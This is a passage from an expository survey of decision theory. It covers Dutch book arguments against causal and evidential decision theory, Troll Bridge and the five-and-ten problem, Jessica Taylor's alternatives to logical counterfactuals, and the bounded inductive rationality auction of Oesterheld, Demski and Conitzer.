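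Where the argument does apply, it affects FDT as well as CDT. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is good, but knows less than the agent about what the agent will choose. Then, given everything the agent knows about itself, taking one box is no further evidence about the prediction. The opaque box is equally likely to be full conditional on either action, so the conditional expectation of taking both boxes is $1,000 higher. A theory that recommends one box because the prediction and the action depend on the same algorithm would have counterfactual expectations that differ from the conditional ones, and a bookmaker could exploit the difference. Demski considers this an unfortunate consequence of his argument, but accepts it.

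Demski asked in *When is CDT Dutch bookable* what setting and assumptions would turn his first sketch into a general theorem. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) developed a related argument in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. They describe a single choice in which following CDT loses money on average, and extend it to a Dutch book that takes place over time.

### Is a sure loss a mistake?

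A defender of CDT can accept that the agent loses 10 cents but deny that it chose badly. They can argue that buying the ticket and selling it were each the best choice at the time, and that the agent couldn't control its later choice when it made the earlier one.

This defence conflicts with a common reason for taking both boxes. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* says that the simplest argument for taking both relies on the principle that an agent shouldn't choose an act if it knows of a specific alternative that would have left it better off. The philosopher Arif Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports a similar one for sequences of choices. An agent that buys the ticket and sells it back knows that it would have been 10 cents better off doing neither. Causal decision theorists therefore need to explain why the principle holds for one choice but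 not for two.

*A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) concerns Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about someone who wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss and can't remember any earlier waking. On waking, "thirders" give heads a probability of one third, and "halfers" give it one half. Christopher Hitchcock had constructed a Dutch book against halfers who follow CDT, and this paper constructs one against thirders who do. It suggests that the Dutch book works because CDT lets the values of outcomes that the agent knows to be impossible influence its choice. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, for example, CDT counts the $1,001,000 that the agent would get by taking both boxes when the opaque one is full.

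But thirders who follow EDT also face a Dutch book, which Rachael Briggs constructed in 2010. Even an agent that escapes every Dutch book can still choose badly. When the researcher wrote to the stock-trading agent about a possible scandal, conditioning on its options led it to pay $100 million, although beforehand it would have preferred a policy of refusing. Demski points out that EDT is consistent over time when payoffs depend only on the actions the agent actually takes. What the agent does in one situation then can't affect its payoff in another, so it has no reason to want its later choices to be different. The scandal case doesn't meet this condition, because whether the researcher sends her message depends on what the agent would do on receiving it.

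More generally, the method of logical induction may not work for decisions. Weakening the ban on Dutch books worked for beliefs because the problem was a shortage of computing power. An agent with unlimited deduction would know every digit of pi, and a limited agent needs a standard that allows for its ignorance. But an agent with unlimited deduction would still not know what "if I had defected" means when it provably cooperates, so limiting the bookmaker's computing power doesn't remove that difficulty.

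The bookmaker's tickets also differ from bets on a digit of pi, which can't change the digit. The tickets depend on the agent's own action, and they might influence it. Demski allows that different laws of probability might apply to things an agent controls, but doesn't know what those laws would be.

### Learning to agree

Demski wants an agent's counterfactual expectations to end up equal to its conditional expectations without being calculated from them. The agent would have to learn from experience that the two agree. Demski doesn't conclude that the agent should simply use its conditional expectations, because that leads to the wrong choice at Troll Bridge.

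*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* first considers a permissive theory, in which the agent's language includes counterfactuals of the form "if A were true, C would be true" as basic sentences, not defined in terms of probabilities. The only firm rule is that if A and the counterfactual are both true, then C is true. Traders can buy and sell these counterfactuals like any other sentences.

Suppose an agent of this kind plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly against a perfect predictor, with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. Two groups of traders disagree about the payoffs. On a day when the agent is equally likely to take one box or both, their estimates are:

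| | If it took one box | If it took both |
|---|---|---|
| Traders who hold the prediction fixed | $5 | $6 |
| Traders who let the prediction vary | $10 | $1 |

The agent takes one box and gets $10, as the second group expected. But the first group can now bet that taking both would have paid $11, since the opaque box was evidently full. Nothing the agent observes can refute this, because it didn't take both. If most of the money in the market backs the first group's claim, the price moves toward $11, and the second group loses what it staked on $1. The agent may therefore keep believing that taking both boxes would have paid more, however many times it plays. Demski presents this as an unproved suspicion that somebody should check.

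Eisenstat once defended such an agent. The agent might believe that the predictor fills the box only when the agent takes one box as an experiment. It never takes one box for any other reason, so its experience can't contradict this belief. Demski replies that a learning rule that allows this belief may also stop an agent from learning by experiment in the five-and-ten problem, where the answer should be easy to find.

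The second group would have kept its stake if its bet had been conditional, because a conditional bet is cancelled if its condition turns out false. Demski therefore suggests using conditional bets as a basic kind of contract. With ordinary conditional probabilities, if PA proves that A implies C, the probability of C given A must be 1, so at Troll Bridge the proof that crossing leads to an explosion determines the value of crossing. Demski wants contracts whose prices don't have to follow such a proof, so that an agent that has always crossed safely can continue to expect a safe crossing. He admits that this departs radically from the usual formula for conditional probability. The agent would probably still need a rule that keeps the probability of every action above zero, since it learns nothing from a bet whose condition never comes true.

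An agent on its own never observes what the options it didn't take would have led to, but a human supervisor could also provide evidence by correcting the counterfactual expectations that look most wrong. Demski suggests this for artificial agents, and notes that people couldn't give feedback on every option and aren't good at estimating long-term value. The agent would learn its supervisor's counterfactuals, including any mistakes in them.

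## Can a decision maker do without counterpossibles?

In *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*, Jessica Taylor describes a robot that reads its own source code, a program called A, and then takes action X, although it believed it could take action Y. Later it runs A on the same observations, and A returns X. To say that it could have taken Y, the robot seems to need a world where A returns Y on those observations, but no such world is possible. Taylor doubts that anyone can give a good account of such worlds, because reasoning about them eventually leads to a contradiction. She looks for ways to make decisions without them.

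Defenders of CDT prefer to suppose that the robot's hand moves contrary to its program. This supposition breaks the laws of physics rather than logic. Taylor imagines a demon that destroys the universe if it finds a violation of physics. The laws always hold, so the demon never acts and shouldn't affect anyone's choice. But an agent that reasons this way would conclude that every option except the one its program selects would end the universe.

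### No fact about the other option

Taylor's first alternative is counterfactual nonrealism, the view that there are only the actions an agent takes and the observations it gets, and no fact about what would have happened if it had acted differently. While deciding, the agent doesn't know which action it will take, so it can use the "if" of elementary logic to work out what each action implies given its other beliefs. It then takes the action with the best guaranteed result.

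Taylor applies this rule to a prisoner's dilemma in *Subjective implication decision theory in critical agentialism*. The agent believes that it runs on a computer C, and that another computer, C′, started in the same state and works in the same way. It gets 10 if C′ cooperates, plus 1 if C defects. It reasons as follows:

1. If I cooperate, C cooperates, because I run on C.
2. If C cooperates, so does C′, because the two computers produce the same output from the same observations.
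3. So if I cooperate, I get 10. By the same steps, if I defect, I get 1.

The agent cooperates. It never had to imagine C's program returning something other than its actual output, because it didn't yet know that output.

Once the agent has acted, it can work out that C was always going to cooperate, so every implication about defecting becomes trivially true. Taylor accepts that the useful implications are temporary, and that this makes it hard for one agent to judge another. An observer with a faster computer may already know what the agent will do, and then has no informative implications to use in criticising it.

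The agent may also find out too early what it will do. Taylor added a note to her post on subjective implication saying that this rule, like proof-based UDT, leads to spurious proofs by default. An agent facing the five-and-ten problem could therefore still take the $5. Her remedy is to have the agent play chicken, but she concedes that Troll Bridge is then a problem. So nonrealism removes the impossible supposition only while something keeps the agent from predicting its own action.

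The rule also makes the agent change its mind in a counterfactual mugging based on a coin toss. The agent would decide to pay before the toss, but once it has seen the coin land the wrong way, paying implies only a loss, so it refuses.

Choosing a policy in advance would avoid this, but Demski objects that the "if" of elementary logic is the wrong one for policies. In what he calls the happy dance problem, an agent has a 50 per cent chance of winning a prize. It assigns a probability of 0.4 to winning and dancing, and 0.1 to winning and not dancing. To evaluate a policy of not dancing, it conditions on "if I win, I don't dance". This removes the 0.4, so the chance of winning falls to 0.1 / 0.6, or about 17 per cent. Conditioning on "if I win, I dance" removes only the 0.1, so the chance of winning is 0.4 / 0.9, or about 44 per cent. Dancing therefore seems to help the agent win, although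 it dances only after winning. Taylor replies that the agent should decide whether to dance once it knows it has won, which removes the problem. But an agent that always waits to decide will refuse to pay in the mugging.

### A supposition that can be used only once

Taylor later made nonrealism more precise with linear logic. In ordinary logic, a proof can use a premise any number of times, but in linear logic a premise is a resource that the proof uses up. Taylor gives the example of a vending machine that sells a candy bar for $1 and gum for $1. From a single dollar, you can prove that you get the candy bar, or that you get the gum, but not that you get both.

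The five-and-ten problem has two rules of this kind:

- Start → End and $5
- Start → End and $10

The agent has one Start. It can construct a proof that ends with $5 or one that ends with $10, and each proof is also a plan it can carry out. It looks for the proof that ends with the most money and takes the $10.

Taylor connects this to the agent's program, M, by adding that taking a note also produces a record of which note the agent took. From the record "I took ten", one can infer that M returns "ten". The agent gets the record only by acting, so within the model it can't work out what M returns before acting and use that to rule out an option.

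In Taylor's interpretation, there can't be a fact about what follows from each option, because stating both facts would use Start twice. But the rules of proof still let the agent take either option. The alternatives therefore exist only in the agent's map of the world.

The model works only if the agent has no other way to learn M's output. If the agent becomes certain that M returns "five", supposing that it takes the $10 leads to a contradiction, and spurious proofs become possible again. Taylor's solution is essentially the same as Benson-Tilsen's, which is to look for the best outcome first.

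A commenter doubts that linear logic contributes much. In Newcomb's problem, the agent has to use the fact that its program returns "one box" twice, once for the predictor's calculation and once for its own choice. If that fact were a resource, the first use would consume it. Taylor avoids this by treating facts about programs as reusable, so reasoning about copies and predictors still relies on ordinary logic. She replies that the model needs no infinite search for proofs, works better for several decisions in a row, and also applies to agents that don't know their own code. Those are real advantages, but none helps an agent that has already predicted its own action.

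### Supposing different source code

Taylor's second alternative keeps facts about what would have happened. If the robot had taken Y after reading that its code was A, it would have had a different policy. One program can't have two policies, so the robot's code would have been some other program, B, and it would have read B instead of A. Kocurek's flexible reading of "my decision algorithm" makes the supposition possible in a similar way, but Taylor's alternative also changes what the robot has already observed about itself. What an agent sees early on then depends on what it would do later, which the usual models of an agent and its environment don't allow.

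Suppose an agent with code A takes the $10. To evaluate taking the $5, it considers a possible world where it has some code B that takes the $5 and ends up with $5. A proof that A takes the $10 implies nothing about B, so the proof can't produce a spurious result. The agent doesn't need to play chicken either.

But it does have to choose B. A commenter points out that many programs would take the $5, and Taylor agrees that nothing picks out one of them, though she thinks the choice makes no difference in most decision problems. Another commenter suggests a copy of A with a single exception for the present situation. Taylor accepts this as one version of her proposal but warns that some ways of changing the code, such as inserting special cases, are "stupid" and that a troll could punish them, for example by blowing up the bridge whenever it finds an exception in an agent's code.

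The agent could instead ask what could have led it to have different code. Its programmers would have written something else, and they would have had some reason to. Taylor expects this chain of causes to lead back to different random events, initial conditions or even laws of physics. Demski worries that the resulting worlds would be too unlike the real one. In his example, an agent repeatedly chooses between going left, which gives a reward of 10, and going right, which gives 5. After long experience, only a very odd program would go right. Perhaps the worlds that contain such programs are also odd, and going right there gives 100. The agent would then go right because of what happens in those worlds, but get only 5 in the real one.

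Demski thinks the agent might do this again and again. A program could go right whenever it has done so on less than a tenth of its turns, in a world that rewards this highly. Whenever the real agent has gone right less than a tenth of the time, that program would go right, so going right looks attractive to the agent again. The agent would never learn to go left more than 90 per cent of the time. Demski admits that this outcome is far from certain, since nobody has specified how such an agent would reason.

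Taylor replies that keeping the code fixed is even stranger, because one then has to suppose that a program which always picks the best option picks the worse one while still being a program that always picks the best. It is easier to imagine that the agent isn't such a program. She is probably right, but Demski's objection applies even to worlds that are easy to imagine. An agent that conditions on a cosmic ray also considers a possible world, and it still undervalues its best action. Taylor herself compares the problem to the smoking lesion and expects her proposal to have a lot in common with EDT.

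This alternative does remove the impossible supposition, but the agent still has to decide what else changes with its action, now in the history of its code rather than in arithmetic. Taylor at first preferred this alternative to nonrealism. After working on the linear logic model, she leaned back towards nonrealism, partly because different source code requires many deterministic universes rather than one.

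### Scoring only the actions taken

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) defines good choice without mentioning the rewards other options would have given. The agent faces an endless series of decisions. In each round it picks one of finitely many options and gets a reward between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't define rewards, even unknown ones, for the options the agent doesn't pick.

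The motivating example is a choice between two options. The first pays 0.5. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew all the logical consequences of its beliefs would know which option it was going to choose. If it were the first, the second would be worth 1, so the agent should choose the second instead. If it were the second, that option would be worth 0, so the agent should choose the first instead. So no such agent can always choose the option it knows to be best.

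Oesterheld and colleagues therefore judge the agent by its record. In each round, the agent estimates the reward it will get. It also considers a list of hypotheses, which are programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent rejects a hypothesis in any round where the promise is higher than its own estimate. It is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

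- **No overestimation.** The average of (estimate − reward) over all rounds so far ends up at or below zero in the limit.
- **Coverage.** If the agent rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, it must also have tested it, by taking the option it recommends. The sum of (reward − promise) over those tests must fall without limit as the rejections continue.

One hypothesis is "choose the first option and get 0.5". Every test of it yields exactly the promised 0.5, so the sum stays at 0 and the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate must therefore be at least 0.5. Since the agent may not overestimate, its average reward must also reach 0.5. The second option yields 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent must choose the first option in all but a vanishing share of rounds. This argument does not use the reward of 1 that the second option would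 have yielded.

A program can meet both conditions by holding an auction. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The highest bidder determines the action, pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round, which shrinks over time but adds up to an unlimited amount. Suppose the hypothesis "choose the second option and get 1" receives 1/n in round n. It can outbid its rival only when it has more than 0.5, and then it loses everything it bid. If it wins around round 100, it can't win again until about round 165, and then not until about round 272. It keeps winning, but less and less often.

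This solves the problem of the two buttons, where an agent based on logical induction could press the $5 button forever. The hypothesis that the other button pays $10 predicts a higher reward than the agent is earning, so the agent has to test it, without needing a random device, and the button does pay $10. But the agent must also test overoptimistic hypotheses, including one that predicts a large reward for pressing a fatal button.

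Oesterheld and colleagues prove several general results:

- If some option always pays at least a certain amount when the agent takes it, and the agent can quickly identify the option and the amount, its average reward is at least as high in the long run. It therefore learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and it can't keep losing money to a bookmaker if it could safely decline.
- If an option's payoffs look random to any sufficiently fast program, the agent learns to value it at its average. For example, it learns to take a bet that pays the value of a remote binary digit of pi over a sure payment of less than 0.5.
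- The agent needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses. Otherwise one of them could predict its choice, recommend something else and promise 1, and the agent could never test it.

The first result also covers the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. The copy makes the same move as the agent in every round, so the agent gets 2 whenever it cooperates, and it learns to cooperate. It would also learn to cross Troll Bridge if it faced the bridge repeatedly. PA is consistent, so every crossing is safe, and no proof about what crossing would imply can override that record.

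Two agents that aren't copies can also learn to cooperate, although each cares only about the current round. But the theorem shows only that some such agents exist. The proof builds a pair that cooperate in nearly all rounds and coordinate their tests. When one tests "defect and get 3", the other defects, so the tester gets only 1, which counts against the hypothesis. The same method can produce pairs that settle on almost any pattern that gives each player more than 1 on average, including patterns much worse than cooperation.

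A more common standard for learning agents is regret, the difference between the reward the agent got and the reward its best alternative would have given. Oesterheld and colleagues reject this standard using a version of Newcomb's problem. If the agent takes one box with probability p, taking one box gives a reward of 1/4 + p/2, and taking both gives p/4 more. An agent that always takes one box gets 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, because taking both would have given 1, a reward that no agent actually receives. An agent that always takes both gets 0.25 and has no regret. Minimising regret in this problem would therefore mean minimising reward.

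The standard no longer uses an impossible supposition, but a hypothesis still may. A hypothesis can be any program, including one that works out its promises from a causal graph or by supposing that PA is false. The agent doesn't need to know whether the method makes sense, because it judges the hypothesis by its results. This works only if there are many decisions. The theory guarantees nothing about any particular round, so it doesn't provide what Soares and Fallenstein wanted, a definition of the best action in a single decision. It also assumes that the agent cares only about the present reward, not about how its choice affects later decisions.

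### Leong's circle

Chris Leong agrees with Taylor that it makes no literal sense to ask what would follow if 1 + 1 were 3. He regards counterfactuals as a tool that agents construct. In the discussion of *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*, he points out that if an agent's model includes everything about the agent, only one decision is possible and the problem is trivial. A real decision problem requires adding at least one alternative, and one way to do this is to remove information until several decisions are consistent with what remains.

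In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the agent could forget what it will choose and what is in the opaque box, but remember that the predictor is always right. That leaves two consistent possibilities, in which it either takes one box and gets $1,000,000 or takes both and gets $1,000. It could instead remember what is in the opaque box and forget that the predictor is always right, and then taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. Both versions are consistent, so consistency alone doesn't determine what the agent should forget.

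Choosing the version that is more useful to agents requires asking how agents would do if they used each one, which is itself a counterfactual question. Leong concludes that counterfactuals make sense only from within a perspective that already uses them, and he offered a prize, announced in *$1000 USD prize*, for the best post about this claim. He considers this circularity tolerable, since the alternative may be reaching a point where one can give no justification at all.

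One reply to the prize announcement is that the circularity isn't special to counterfactuals. Philosophers have long discussed the problem of the criterion, which is that any test for telling good beliefs from bad ones needs a justification, and the justification needs a test. Leong thinks other concepts, such as probability, may be circular too, but suspects there is more to the case of counterfactuals. The reply still weakens his claim as an objection to any particular theory, because if every standard is circular, circularity gives no reason to prefer one theory of counterfactuals to another.

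The winning entry, *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"*, by tailcalled, argues that people made up counterfactuals but not causality. Evolution produces many organisms with slightly different DNA, and some do better than others. This process doesn't require counterfactuals about what a different organism would have done, because the different organisms exist. If a process selects agents for achieving certain results in a world with causes, the best of them will reason causally. This explains how creatures could come to use counterfactuals without first justifying them. But evolution compares organisms that actually differ, which fits Taylor's supposition about different source code much better than the supposition that one algorithm returned a different output.

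Others appeal to Pearl's interventions, which are not circular once one has a model. One commenter on Taylor's post admits that different ways of changing the model can give different answers, and accepts the choice between them as a design decision. This is reasonable for an engineer with a clear purpose, but Leong asks how one would show that one design serves that purpose better than another.

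### Does comparing options mean supposing them?

A possible objection is that none of these proposals can succeed, because comparing two options already means supposing each of them. Taylor concedes that decision theory is hard to do without assuming something like free will, since otherwise there would be only one possible action and nothing to compare it with.

An agent can suppose something false without supposing anything it has ruled out. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, 2025) recommends a framework by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker that uses this idea. In Leonard Savage's classic framework, an agent must rank every way of assigning outcomes to states of the world, including absurd ones such as an act that causes a nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. In Jeffrey and Bolker's, it ranks only statements it considers possible,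 and a statement with probability zero has no value. The statements can be about the agent's own actions. Suppose the agent will take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and thinks the two equally likely. Then "I take the $5" has a value of 5, "I take the $10" has a value of 10, and "I take one of the notes" has a value of 7.5.

In a related account, Mullen (2018) holds that a person's options are typically the decisions they are certain they can make, and that what counts as an option depends on the person's own perspective. So even if an observer proves that someone will decline an offer, accepting it can remain one of that person's options.

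This answers the objection for an agent that is still undecided, but it doesn't keep the agent undecided long enough to choose well. Herrmann and colleagues don't claim to solve every problem of this kind, and they present the framework as a way to describe beliefs and preferences, not as a rule for choosing.

By contrast, an agent using the auction of Oesterheld and colleagues can choose without supposing anything about the options it rejects. Each hypothesis recommends only one option, and the agent compares the bids. A recommendation such as "press the right button and get $10" is itself a supposition about pressing the button, but it works like a conditional bet. If the agent presses the other button, it never has to decide whether the promise would have come true.

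The objection has more force when someone evaluates a choice whose outcome they already know. An engineer who has proved that her program takes the $5 will want to say that it should have taken the $10. She can say this without supposing anything impossible, because she could have installed a different program. But suppose her program plays a prisoner's dilemma against an identical program on a distant machine, which she can't alter, and both cooperate. Installing a program that defects would have earned her 3 instead of 2. Anyone who still thinks the original program was right to cooperate must be supposing that its algorithm returned "defect" on both machines, which is impossible.
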